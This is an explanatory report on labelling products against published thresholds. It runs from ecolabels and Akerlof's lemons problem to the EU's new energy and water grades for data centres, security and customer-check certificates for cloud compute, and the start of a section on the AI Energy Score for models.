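# Labelling AI systems and compute services against published, verifiable thresholds

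## How threshold labels work

A threshold label is a mark or grade showing that a product or service meets published criteria that an outsider can test. Familiar examples include the EU Ecolabel's flower on detergent bottles, the blue Energy Star logo on American dishwashers, and the A to G scale on European refrigerators. A public or private body publishes the criteria, sellers apply for the mark or declare a grade, and someone checks that the criteria are met. The body revises the criteria as the products and services on the market improve.

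Governments, standards bodies and companies have begun to try parts of this method on artificial intelligence (AI) models, the companies that develop them and the data centres that run them. Some properties are much harder to measure than others. A meter can record how much electricity a data centre uses, but there is no such instrument for measuring how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack. This section starts with household goods because the method has been used on them for decades.

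### Why buyers need a label

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, gives the standard account of the problem. Its example is used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The seller of a used car knows its condition, but the buyer does not.

A version of the example with round numbers shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. Buyers cannot tell one car from another, so they will pay only for the average. At a price of $1,000, only the owners of cars worth less than $1,000 want to sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who will not pay $1,000 for it. If the price drops to $750, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, and the average falls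 again. No cars are sold at any price, because at any price p up to $2,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers, which is less than p. Above $2,000, every owner would sell, but buyers value the average car at only $1,500.

Akerlof's example has no label, and adding one changes the outcome. If an independent inspector marks every car worth at least $1,000 to its owner, the marked cars are worth $1,500 on average to their owners and $2,250 to buyers. All of them can therefore sell at $2,000, even though buyers still do not know the value of any particular car. If the cut-off is only $100, the marked cars on offer at a price p are worth three quarters of (100 + p) to buyers, which covers the price only while p is $300 or less. Owners of cars worth more than $300 keep them, even if the cars are marked. A low cut-off thus does almost nothing for sellers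 of the best cars, which is one argument for using several grades instead of a single pass.

When buyers cannot see the quality of new goods, manufacturers invest less in it. If shoppers cannot see that a refrigerator has thicker insulation, the manufacturer cannot charge for it and has little reason to add it.

Labels are only one remedy. Akerlof also discussed guarantees, brand names and the licensing of professions. A guarantee helps when the buyer will notice a failure, and a brand helps when buyers come back and compare. Neither helps much with a quality the buyer never observes. A chatbot subscriber can judge whether its answers are useful, but cannot see how much electricity each answer uses or how the chatbot would respond to a malicious user.

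The argument assumes that buyers want the hidden quality and would pay for it, which limits it more for AI than for appliances. An efficient refrigerator lowers its owner's electricity bill, but when a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the benefit goes mostly to people who aren't its customers. Customers may therefore decline to pay for this quality, however clear the label is.

### The life of an ecolabel

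ISO 14024, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, is the fullest rulebook for a label of this kind. It governs Type I ecolabels. The second edition, *Environmental labels and declarations* (2018), defines a Type I programme as a voluntary one in which a third party, independent of both supplier and purchaser, applies several criteria. The third party licenses its label to products that are preferable overall within their category, judged across the life cycle from raw material to disposal. The third edition, *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (May 2026), deprecates the phrase "Type I environmental label" in favour of "ecolabel". The older name is still in common use and helps to separate these labels from looser green claims.

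The EU Ecolabel, which dates from 1992, follows these rules. In March 2026 it covered 116,692 goods and services under 3,541 licences, according to the European Commission (2026). *Regulation (EC) No 66/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) is its legal basis and sets out each step in detail.

A programme begins by choosing a product category, which ISO defines as a group of products that can fulfil equivalent functions. ISO recommends a feasibility study at this point to establish who the suppliers are, how much room there is for improvement, and whether data and test methods exist. The EU's "product group" also depends on whether consumers see the products as similar. It can include services as well as goods, whether free or paid, so a free chatbot would qualify in principle. However, the European Commission cannot consider requests for new groups in 2026, according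 to its *Product Groups and Criteria*. Some categories fail at this stage. For example, the Commission studied food and animal feed and decided not to write criteria for them, though it may reconsider as tools for measuring their environmental impact develop.

Some of a label's criteria are environmental, and others require the product to do its job. Without these function criteria, a detergent could earn the label by leaving out the ingredients that clean. AI labels face the same problem, since a model that refuses every request uses little electricity and never helps a criminal. A product must meet every applicable criterion, so a good result on one cannot make up for failing another. EU law also bars goods from the label if they contain substances classed as toxic, carcinogenic or hazardous to the environment. The Commission may grant exceptions for specific categories of goods where replacing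 the substances is not technically feasible, or where a product performs significantly better overall than others in its category.

The European Union also set an indicative level of strictness: the criteria should correspond to the best 10–20% of products on the market, by environmental performance, at the time of adoption. Drafters settle the exact share case by case, aiming to promote the cleanest products while leaving consumers enough choice. The share is of products on offer, not sales, so labelled goods could make up much more or much less than a fifth of what people buy. Drafters must also publish a technical report with the draft criteria, giving the scientific grounds for each criterion, the test method, an estimate of testing costs and the improvement they expect over the average product.

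The draft then goes out for consultation. The organisers must hold at least two open working-group meetings, publish the draft at least a month before the first, and answer every comment, stating whether they accept it and why. They also consult the European Union Ecolabelling Board. According to the European Commission's *Setting EU-wide standards of environmental excellence*, the board brings together the national bodies that run the scheme and 13 outside organisations, among them the conservation group WWF, the European Consumer Organisation and the chemical industry's association. The Commission adopts the criteria after a regulatory committee has approved them by qualified majority. This process takes time, but a laboratory could not set the criteria alone. It can measure the phosphorus in a detergent and the energy used to make it, but weighing one against the other is a judgement that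 people with different interests will make differently.

A manufacturer who wants the label applies to the "competent body" of a member state, a national office that must be independent and neutral. The application fee runs from €200 to €2,000, with lower ceilings for small firms, and the annual fee cannot exceed €25,000 per product group. The competent body checks the documents, gives preference to tests from accredited laboratories, and inspects the place of production where appropriate. Writing the criteria, running the tests and awarding the label are therefore largely separate jobs, although the applicant pays for the tests. ISO requires labelling programmes to be able to show that their funding creates no conflict of interest.

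An applicant who passes signs a contract with the competent body, and the product gets a registration number and an entry in a public register. The holder must report later changes to the product, but needs a new application only if they affect compliance. This is easy to judge for paint, but for a software service that its provider updates every few weeks, somebody has to repeat the test to find out. The competent body also checks labelled products regularly, sometimes by spot check, and may ask to enter the premises at any reasonable time without notice. This guards against fraud as well as gradual changes in the product. If a product fails, the body forbids further use of the label and keeps the fees.

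Finally, the criteria expire. The European Commission usually sets them for three to five years, and they are normally reviewed every four years, according to the EU Ecolabel's German site. If the Commission prolongs the criteria, contracts renew automatically. If it revises them, every holder has to renew its contract under the revised criteria. ISO aims for only the best products on the market to qualify for the label at any time. Without revision, ordinary products would also qualify as competitors catch up.

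### Kinds of label and kinds of threshold

The EU Ecolabel is an endorsement label, meaning a product either has the mark or does not. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, works the same way. The Trump administration tried to end Energy Star in 2025, but by February 2026 Congress had given it just over $33 million, according to KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). Under an agreement of 3 March 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is transferring leadership of the program to the Department of Energy, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR* gives July 2027 as the completion date.

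The fight over Energy Star raised the question of who should run a label. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, told KIOS that a private company would fill the gap if people found the information useful enough. Akerlof's argument requires a tester whom buyers believe, but that tester could be public or private, and ISO 14024 allows both. A private successor would, however, start without Energy Star's main asset, a logo that almost 90% of Americans recognise.

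An endorsement label is quick to read, but it gives manufacturers no reason to improve beyond the cut-off. Because applying is voluntary, a product without the label may have failed, or its maker may never have applied. A graded label, such as A to G or one to five stars, gives every maker a next step to aim for. If the law also makes the label compulsory, this removes the ambiguity of a missing label, since even the worst products must show their grade. However, a graded label requires finer measurement, good enough to sort products into five or seven classes, and regulators have to rescale the grades when products crowd into the top ones.

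Plain disclosure gives buyers information without judging the product. The main environmental example is the environmental product declaration, a set of figures on a product's impacts with no pass mark. EPD International's *ISO 14025:2026 is published!* (2026) announced that ISO had issued a major revision of ISO 14025, the standard for these declarations, that year. Disclosure suits professional purchasers who can use the numbers, but gives ordinary shoppers more to read and little help. A company can also make its own claim, though the law increasingly restricts this. CSQA's *Eco-labels*, a summary by an Italian certification company, describes an Italian decree that implements an EU directive and, from 27 September 2026, bars environmental labels without independent certification.

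A mandatory minimum standard differs from all of these because it removes products from sale. It gives buyers no information and does not depend on what they care about, so it suits cases where the harm falls on other people. The same tests can be used to ban the worst products and label the best. The US Department of Energy already writes the test procedures behind Energy Star and enforces compulsory efficiency standards for many of the same products, according to Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. On the day of the Energy Star agreement, it also went to court to collect a civil penalty from Friedrich, an air-conditioner company, over violations of those standards.

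Any of these schemes except plain disclosure needs a threshold, and thresholds come in two forms. An absolute threshold is a fixed value that does not depend on how other products score. EPA (2025) lists pass levels of this form for packaged terminal heat pumps, the through-the-wall units common in hotel rooms. For one group of them, those of non-standard size with a capacity between 7,000 and 15,000 British thermal units per hour, the heating efficiency must be at least

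3.1 − 0.025 × (capacity ÷ 1,000).

A unit with a capacity of 10,000 must therefore deliver at least 2.85 units of heat for each unit of electricity, and one with a capacity of 14,000 at least 2.75. The threshold varies with capacity, but a manufacturer can calculate it without knowing anything about competitors.

A relative threshold is a cut-off defined by comparison, either with the rest of the market ("the best 15%") or with a reference product ("a third less electricity than the standard model"). Comparison with the market keeps a label selective without any further decision, but a product can lose its label because rivals improved, and some product always passes, even if every product in the category is bad. This guaranteed pass is a serious defect when the label covers dangerous properties, because the least dangerous of five unsafe systems would still earn it. Percentages also need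 a large market, since if only five companies offer comparable models, the best 20% is one company.

The EU Ecolabel combines the two forms. Its drafters look at the market to decide how strict to be, then set fixed requirements that hold until the criteria expire. During that time, manufacturers have a stable target, and the share of products that meet it can grow well past 20%.

### What could carry a label in AI

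Four different things in AI could carry a label, and a claim about one of them often fails to hold for another.

A model is the product of training and consists of a very large set of numbers, together with the design that turns an input into an output. A deployed system is what people use, such as a chatbot or coding assistant. It combines a model with instructions, filters, tools and an interface. A developer is the organisation that trains models and decides how to test, guard and release them. A computing facility is a data centre that houses many processors, and a cloud service rents out the use of such processors to customers remotely. The EU's rating scheme for data centres applies to the facility.

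The electricity used to produce an answer depends on the model, the system around it, and the processors and cooling of the facility that runs it. A model that anyone can download may run in hundreds of facilities and use different amounts of electricity in them. The European Union handles a related problem with manufactured goods by requiring every facility that makes a labelled product to meet any criteria set for production facilities. Whether a system gives harmful answers depends heavily on its filters, so a buyer can learn little about the bare model from a test of the deployed system, or about the system from a test of the bare model.

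ISO 14024 applies to products, which it defines as goods or services, so it does not cover a developer as a company. Environmental policy has a separate instrument for organisations, the EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS). The European Commission contrasts the two, noting that EMAS does not work on a pass-or-fail basis and that organisations that join commit to continuous improvement and to giving the public relevant information. A company certified for good management can still sell a poor product, and buyers can easily mistake the certificate for a judgement of the product.

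### Five conditions for a property worth labelling

A label covers particular properties of the object that carries it, and some properties suit threshold labelling better than others. This report judges their suitability against five conditions. ISO has no such list, although its rules support most of the conditions in general terms.

1. **A functional unit.** There is a fixed amount of useful service for which one can compare products, such as 1,000 answered queries.
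2. **A repeatable test.** Two competent laboratories get the same result, within a margin smaller than the differences that the label reports.
3. **Agreement on direction.** The people concerned agree which way is better, other things being equal.
4. **A reason for the cut-off.** Whoever sets the line can explain why it lies there and not somewhat higher or lower.
5. **Stability.** The product, and the meaning of the test, hold still until the next revision.

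ISO's reference to "equivalent functions" comes close to the first condition. Its rule that criteria may separate products only where the difference is significant, given the accuracy of the test, comes close to the second. ISO also requires values that assessors can check objectively and a defined period of validity. It gives little guidance on which direction counts as better, beyond requiring reasonable steps towards consensus, presumably because most people agree that less pollution is better.

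A refrigerator's electricity use meets the conditions about as well as anything does. The useful service is keeping a certain volume cold for a certain time, say 300 litres at 4 °C for a year. Even here, the choice of unit affects the ranking. Suppose a 600-litre refrigerator uses 240 kilowatt-hours a year and a 200-litre one uses 110. The larger one uses less electricity per litre (0.40 kilowatt-hours against 0.55) but more than twice as much per household. A label that ranks by electricity use per litre rewards efficient engineering but also favours big refrigerators. The right unit depends on whether the buyer has already decided how much space to fill.

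To measure a refrigerator's energy use, a technician runs it in a chamber at a set temperature and reads the meter. If a second laboratory's result is typically within 3% of the first, the test can reliably distinguish grades that are 20% apart, but not grades that are 2% apart. People agree on which grades are better because no one prefers a refrigerator that draws more power for the same cooling.

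The cut-off is the weakest of the five. There is no physical reason to set a refrigerator's limit at 150 kilowatt-hours a year rather than 151, so the reason has to come from the market or from costs. A label body can aim for the best fifth of models, as the EU Ecolabel does, or it can work out when efficiency pays for itself. If an efficient model costs €120 more, saves 80 kilowatt-hours a year and electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the owner saves €24 a year and recovers the extra price in five years, well within the life of the appliance. Either method gives a defensible cut-off, and people can accept a slightly arbitrary one because little happens to a refrigerator that just misses it. A cut-off that decides whether a company may release a product, or how heavily the company must guard it, needs a stronger justification.

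Stability is comparatively easy for refrigerators. A refrigerator in use is the same machine that the laboratory tested, apart from some wear, and the market does not change drastically in four years.

An appliance has to meet the threshold for each property separately, and it can do well on one and badly on another. Durability is at least as valuable to the owner as low electricity use, and everyone agrees that more of it is better. But directly testing whether a compressor lasts fifteen years takes fifteen years, and by then the model is long off the market. Label bodies therefore use substitutes, such as accelerated ageing in the laboratory, the length of the guarantee and the supply of spare parts. The label then certifies the substitute, and its value depends on how well the substitute predicts durability.

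## Rating data centres and cloud services

Of the things in AI that could be labelled, data centres are the most like household appliances. They stay in one place, meters record their electricity and water use, and their buildings and cooling equipment change slowly. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted a scheme that will grade large data centres in the European Union from A to G every year, much as the EU already grades appliances. The scheme covers centres that host websites and company software as well as those that train and run AI models.

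The main reason for the scheme is data centres' demand for electricity. Data centres in the EU used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 and will use 114 in 2030, or 3.2% of all EU electricity demand, according to International Energy Agency figures in InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek report on the adopted text.

### Scope and timetable

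The scheme applies to data centres whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Drawing 500 kilowatts continuously would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. The centre's operator is responsible for complying, even if someone else owns the building. Smaller centres and centres under construction can join voluntarily. Operators of centres under construction submit the figures they expect to reach after two calendar years of operation, and must report real figures once the centre opens. Centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt.

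Data centre operators in the EU already have to report most of the information needed for a label. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) created a European database, to which operators must send figures by 15 May each year, generally for the previous calendar year. The figures include total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water intake, renewable energy and reused waste heat. The new regulation turns some of these figures into a public label. The database will generate the first labels automatically by 15 August 2027 and replace them every year. If a member state has not confirmed by 15 August that reporting is complete, the old label can stay valid until the new one appears, but no later than 31 December. Operators must provide the label to anyone who asks for it.

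After the Commission adopted the regulation, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object. They could extend this period by two months but could not amend the text. According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), this scrutiny was still under way on 9 November. Counted from the day of adoption, the basic period ended on 21 November, and an extended one would end on 21 January 2027. The regulation takes effect 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal, so even an extension would leave time for labels in August.

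Missing data are a bigger threat to the timetable. According to IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026), a Commission official told reporters that only half of the roughly 770 centres required to report in 2026 did so. *UE pune presiune pe giganții tehnologici să se alinieze politicilor ecologiste*, an article on the Romanian site DCNews that relays Politico, gives a lower figure of 36%, from a Commission report. A centre that sends no data gets no grade, so unless reporting improves, a buyer in 2027 will not know whether an unlabelled centre is wasteful, too small to be covered, or late in reporting.

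### The two grades

The label grades two ratios. Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The difference is overhead, mostly for cooling and for converting and distributing power. A centre with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a centre takes in per kilowatt-hour used by its computing equipment. The scheme counts freshwater, including river water and groundwater, whereas the 2024 rules referred to drinking water. It excludes water used at the power stations that supply the centre.

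| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less | 0.1 or less |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

These limits come from the March 2026 draft, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). A second draft in July left them unchanged, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) gives the adopted text's limits for classes A and G, which are the same as in the drafts.

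The annex sets classes only for PUE and WUE, although some press reports describe more. IO+, for example, lists five graded metrics, adding waste heat, clean energy and grid flexibility to energy and water. The label gives the other information as percentages or as a yes or no: how much of the energy came from each clean source, whether the centre helps to stabilise the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. There is no overall grade, so a centre can have an A for energy and a G for water.

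All the class limits are absolute thresholds. According to the explanatory memorandum to the draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the European Commission chose them after analysing the first year of reported data and comparing existing laws, benchmarks and standards. Its consultants also ran two surveys and held four workshops with about 150 participants each. The memorandum estimates that the average PUE in Europe is 1.6 (class E) and that the average achievable with today's best technology is 1.2 (class B). Class A is therefore demanding, and data centres have room to improve before many reach the top classes. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and every three years after that.

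PUE is also fairly easy to measure, although the result depends on where the energy is metered. The new rules move the measurement of computing energy closer to the servers, from the power distribution units to the racks. Suppose a centre uses 124 GWh, its distribution units record 100 GWh, and the cables from those units to the racks lose 2 GWh. The old measurement gives a PUE of 1.24 and class B, while the new one gives 124 ÷ 98, or 1.27, and class C. Rack-level metering can only raise PUE in this example, because losses that used to count as computing now count as overhead, although Linklaters expects it to improve PUE values. The change makes the figure more accurate, but grades from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

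### Efficient servers can lower the grade

A more serious weakness of the ratio is that it can get worse when a centre cuts its electricity use. A centre that uses 100 GWh a year for computing and 20 GWh for overhead has a PUE of 120 ÷ 100, or 1.20, which earns class B. Suppose the operator then replaces its servers with ones that do the same work for 75 GWh, and overhead stays at 20 GWh. Total electricity use falls by 21%, from 120 to 95 GWh, but the PUE rises to 95 ÷ 75, or 1.27, and the centre drops to class C.

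In practice overhead would probably fall too, because servers that use less electricity give off less heat. To stay in class B, the centre would have to cut overhead to 18.75 GWh. If overhead and computing both fell by a quarter, overhead would be 15 GWh and the PUE would still be 1.20, so even in this favourable case the operator would get no credit for a large saving.

The same ratio can improve when a centre wastes electricity. Suppose the original centre keeps obsolete servers running that do no useful work, using another 50 GWh plus only 2.5 GWh for cooling. The PUE is then 172.5 ÷ 150, or 1.15, and the centre moves up to class A while using 44% more electricity than before. No operator would buy electricity just to improve a grade, but the label gives an operator with idle servers no reason to turn them off.

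WUE has the same flaw because it divides by the same quantity. If the centre takes in 20 million litres of water a year with either set of servers, its WUE is 0.20 with the old ones and 0.27 with the new ones.

The cause is PUE's functional unit, the kilowatt-hour delivered to a server, whereas customers want the work the server does with that electricity. This is like grading a refrigerator on the share of its electricity that reaches the compressor, regardless of how well it keeps food cold. The memorandum's estimate that cutting PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 reduces electricity use by 25% is correct only if computing energy stays the same.

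The research service Uptime Intelligence complained in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the draft regulation does not address the efficiency of computing equipment. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had acknowledged in *Proposal for the draft EU sustainability rating scheme for data centres* (2025) that a data centre can have a good PUE even if its computing equipment is inefficient, and it proposed a rating that covers both the building and the computers. The Commission may add indicators for computing equipment at the 2028 review.

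It did not start with them for two reasons. Many operators rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, so grading the servers would mean judging the operator on purchases it did not make. Computing work also has no common unit. A server that is efficient at storing photographs may be poor at processing card payments or training a model. A narrower unit, such as a fixed set of questions for an AI model to answer, avoids some of this difficulty, but it rates the model and its hardware together and leaves out most of what data centres do.

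PUE is therefore useful to buyers mainly for comparing how efficiently two operators cool and power similar equipment. It is a poor guide to how much electricity a service needs, and it does not indicate a centre's total electricity use, which the label does not disclose. A very large centre in class A can put far more strain on a local grid than a small one in class F.

### One scale for different places and machines

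The scheme applies the same class limits to a centre in Finland, which can cool its servers with outside air for much of the year, and one in southern Spain, which needs machinery or water. In *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, a press release from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) objects that this distorts comparisons. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to adjust PUE and WUE for local weather using cooling degree days, which measure how far and for how long temperatures exceed a set level.

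The Commission's draft puts the local number of cooling degree days on the label, next to the grade. A document accompanying every label will explain how weather affects PUE. Peters points out that neither changes the grade. Most people who see the letter grade will not read the document.

Whether a grade should be adjusted for climate depends on where the buyer can run its work. A company that can use data centres anywhere in Europe should know that the same computing takes more electricity in a hot place, which an adjusted grade would conceal. A hospital that must keep its data near Seville only needs to compare centres in that area. It can do this on an unadjusted scale because the centres share the same weather, although most of them may fall into two or three classes. The unadjusted scale therefore serves both buyers, but it is harder on operators in hot regions, whose efforts look worse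 to investors than equal efforts further north.

The case for taking account of location is stronger for water than for electricity. An extra kilowatt-hour adds to demand on a grid that covers a wide area, but a litre of water matters far more in a dry river basin than in a wet one. The class does not reflect this difference, so a centre with a WUE of 0.5 is in class D in both. According to InfoCom, operators will also have to state how their water use relates to local water stress, and the common document will explain why the same WUE matters more in some places.

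Evaporating water also cools a data centre with less electricity, so saving energy can mean using more water. Suppose two centres each use 100 GWh for computing. One cools by evaporation and has a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 1.1, which earn it an A for energy and a G for water. The other uses sealed cooling equipment and has a PUE of 1.30 and a WUE of 0.05, which earn it a C for energy and an A for water. The second centre uses 15 GWh more electricity and saves 105 million litres of water, or 7 litres for each extra kilowatt-hour. That exchange is worthwhile in a drought but not beside a large river, so showing the two grades separately is less misleading than averaging them. The 2028 review may consider a combined score, which would have to apply one weighting of water against electricity to the whole continent.

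CCIA Europe argues that the scheme restricts evaporative cooling and penalises the advanced cooling that AI hardware needs. The label itself does not restrict any cooling method, since a centre graded G for water can keep operating as before. Any pressure to change would come from customers, lenders or later laws that use the grades.

One objection to the rating is that it compares AI centres unfairly with ordinary ones. AI processors produce a lot of heat in a small space, and DIGITALEUROPE argues that centres full of them have different cooling needs and score differently on the usual measures. It proposed that operators track only their own progress from May 2027, and that public comparison begin in May 2030, among centres of the same kind. The Commission instead put all centres on one scale from the first year. Its label will show a centre's type, size category and opening date, but the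 EU's existing categories are based on business model, size and back-up arrangements, so they would not distinguish AI centres from others.

AI centres won't necessarily do badly. A heavy, steady computing load spreads fixed overhead across more kilowatt-hours, which lowers PUE, but the extra heat may require more water or more powerful chillers. The more lasting problem for AI buyers, as in the server example, is that two centres with a PUE of 1.2 get the same grade even if one's processors complete three times as much work per kilowatt-hour as the other's.

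### Green certificates

The label's clean energy percentages have caused as much argument as its grades. An operator can generate clean electricity on site, sign a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm, or buy guarantees of origin. These are certificates that a producer receives for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity and can sell separately from the electricity.

The March draft required certificates to come from the same 15 minutes in which the centre used the electricity, where such detailed certificates existed, and from the same zone of the electricity market. The producing plant could be no more than 10 years old, except under existing long-term contracts. For the basic percentage, the July draft no longer required certificates to match the time of use, and it accepted them from any connected zone. It moved the stricter conditions to a separate figure for new generating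 capacity.

A simple example shows why electricity generation and use were matched by time. A centre uses 100 GWh evenly over the year and buys certificates for 100 GWh of solar power, all produced in 4,000 hours of daylight. On an annual count, the centre is 100% renewable. But it used only about 46 GWh during those 4,000 hours, so the other 54 GWh came from whatever generators were running at night and in dull weather.

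Certificates raise the renewable energy percentages on the label but do not affect either letter grade, since neither PUE nor WUE depends on the source of the electricity. IO+, citing EUobserver, is therefore only half right to call certificates a loophole through which centres that run on fossil fuels could earn high ratings. A reader who sees "100%" may well take it literally, though the label helps readers who know the difference by listing certificates, long-term contracts and on-site generation separately.

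Nuclear power caused a separate dispute. *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026) reported that the Commission put off presenting the scheme in early June while this dispute continued. The July draft added a separate category for nuclear energy and a new Low-Emission Energy Factor that combines nuclear and renewable energy. CCIA Europe objects that the new factor lies outside international standards and leaves out sources such as clean hydrogen and electricity from batteries. Choosing which sources a label counts as clean is less technical than choosing a PUE limit, because governments can disagree about whether nuclear electricity deserves credit even when laboratories agree on how much of it a centre used.

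### From a label to a legal minimum

The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards. It opened a consultation on them the day it adopted the label, closing on 14 December 2026. The label only requires an operator to publish its grade, but one whose centre fell short of a minimum standard might have to replace its cooling system, buy different energy or redesign a planned site. According to DCNews, the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said the standards would put more pressure on operators who do not improve voluntarily.

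The details are undecided, and the consultation asks which indicators to use and whether to cover existing centres or only new and renovated ones. IO+ lists possible limits: a PUE below 1.5 for existing centres by 2030, below 1.3 for the design of new ones, and below 1.4 for new ones within three years of opening. It also lists a maximum WUE of 0.4 and a requirement for 100% renewable energy. On the label's scale, a PUE below 1.5 would rule out classes E to G. The average European centre falls within those classes and would have to cut its overhead by more than a sixth. IO+ expects the standards to bind in the second quarter of 2027, but the Commission plans only to propose them then, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a news item from an EU agency. The supporting study runs until early 2028.

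Germany and China have minimum standards for new data centres, and the Netherlands requires new ones to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 or less. DIGITALEUROPE opposes separate minimum standards for energy and water because of the trade-off between them. A centre that cools by evaporating water to meet an energy limit could then break the water limit. Local variation also matters more for minimum standards than for labels, because a buyer can allow for a dry climate when reading a label, but an inspector applying a fixed limit cannot.

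The flaw in PUE would also become more serious under a binding rule. If the centre in the earlier example cut its computing energy from 100 to 50 GWh and overhead stayed at 20, its PUE would be 1.40. It would fail a limit of "below 1.4" despite using 70 GWh instead of 120. Such a large saving with no fall in overhead is unlikely, but a binding rule needs a provision for such cases, whereas readers of a label can judge them for themselves. Similarly, if certificates count towards a requirement for 100% renewable energy, an operator could comply without changing when or where it uses electricity.

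### Certifying security

A compute service could also earn a certificate for security, which energy and water grades don't measure. Security includes whether a thief could copy a customer's model from rented AI processors. Unlike PUE, a security certificate can apply to the cloud service that the customer buys.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for voluntary certificates at three levels (basic, substantial and high). The levels differ in the attacker they assume and in how thorough the assessment is. At the basic level, the assessor must at least review the technical documents. The substantial level assumes attackers with limited skills and resources, and adds tests of whether security functions work. At the high level, testers try to break in, and the service should withstand skilled and well-funded attackers. These thresholds have a clearer rationale than a PUE limit, because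 customers can choose a level based on who might want to steal their data.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft scheme for cloud services in December 2020, but the Commission had still not adopted it at the start of 2026, mainly because of a dispute over who owns the providers. France and some other countries wanted the scheme's top level to exclude providers that foreign governments could order to hand over data, which would have affected the large American companies. Other governments and the American industry objected, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would speed up the drafting of schemes. Testing cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a provider's nationality is a security property at all.

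National schemes assess some of the same things. Auditors in Germany check cloud services against a government catalogue of criteria called C5. France's SecNumCloud has stricter requirements, including protection against foreign law. All these certificates concern the provider's side of the service, so they don't prevent a model from being stolen when its developer leaves a password in public code.

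### Checking customers

A compute provider could also earn a certificate for knowing who its customers are. Training an advanced model takes a large number of processors for weeks or months, and many developers rent them. A provider that checks identities could refuse customers under sanctions, or help the authorities trace an attack launched from its machines. Banks have similar duties, called "know your customer" rules.

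In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule with detailed criteria for American cloud providers. It would legally require them to run a written identification programme, find out whether a customer is foreign, and collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. They would also have to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. A provider with a good programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identification rules. The proposal contains no mark for providers to display, and the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

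Parts of customer identity verification would suit a label. An auditor could check whether a provider holds verified identities for all customers above a certain size, and could also try to open accounts with false documents. If 50 attempts all failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such attempts would succeed. This test is repeatable and gives a numerical result, although the result would depend on how good the false documents were.

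Other conditions are harder to meet. Stricter checks are not better for everyone, because they take up legitimate customers' time, reduce their privacy, and may shut out researchers from countries with poor identity records. Verifying a customer's name also reveals little about what they will do with the processors. A customer who wants to avoid attention can divide the work among several providers or rent through a reseller, so one provider's careful checks achieve less than people might expect from its certificate.

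Providers have little commercial reason to seek such a certificate, because customer checks, like a chatbot's refusals, mainly benefit people other than the customers. Some customers would even prefer an uncertified provider. Governments that want these checks will therefore probably have to require them, as they do for banks, and enforce the requirement with published criteria and outside tests.

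## Rating the energy use of AI models

A data centre's PUE shows how much electricity goes to cooling and other overhead, but not how much work the servers do with the rest. A tester can get closer to measuring that work by giving many AI models the same queries and recording the electricity each one uses. The AI Energy Score does this and rates the models from one to five stars. Salesforce, a business software company, launched it with the AI developer Cohere, Carnegie Mellon University and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The first ratings covered 166 models, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). They cover the energy used to run a finished model, known as inference, but not the energy used to train it.

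### The test

The project tests models on ten tasks, including writing text, summarising, recognising speech and generating images. For each task, it built a set of 1,000 queries, drawn equally from three existing collections. The text generation set contains 369,139 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), so an average query is about 369 tokens, or a little under 300 words.

The AI Energy Score's published method also requires every model to run on the same type of hardware, Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Each model receives one query at a time and goes through the whole set ten times. Software records the energy the GPU uses while reading the queries and producing the answers. The model's score is the average for 1,000 queries, in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour runs a 10-watt bulb for six minutes. The software also records the energy used by the computer's main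 processor and memory, but the rating excludes it because these parts vary more between machines.

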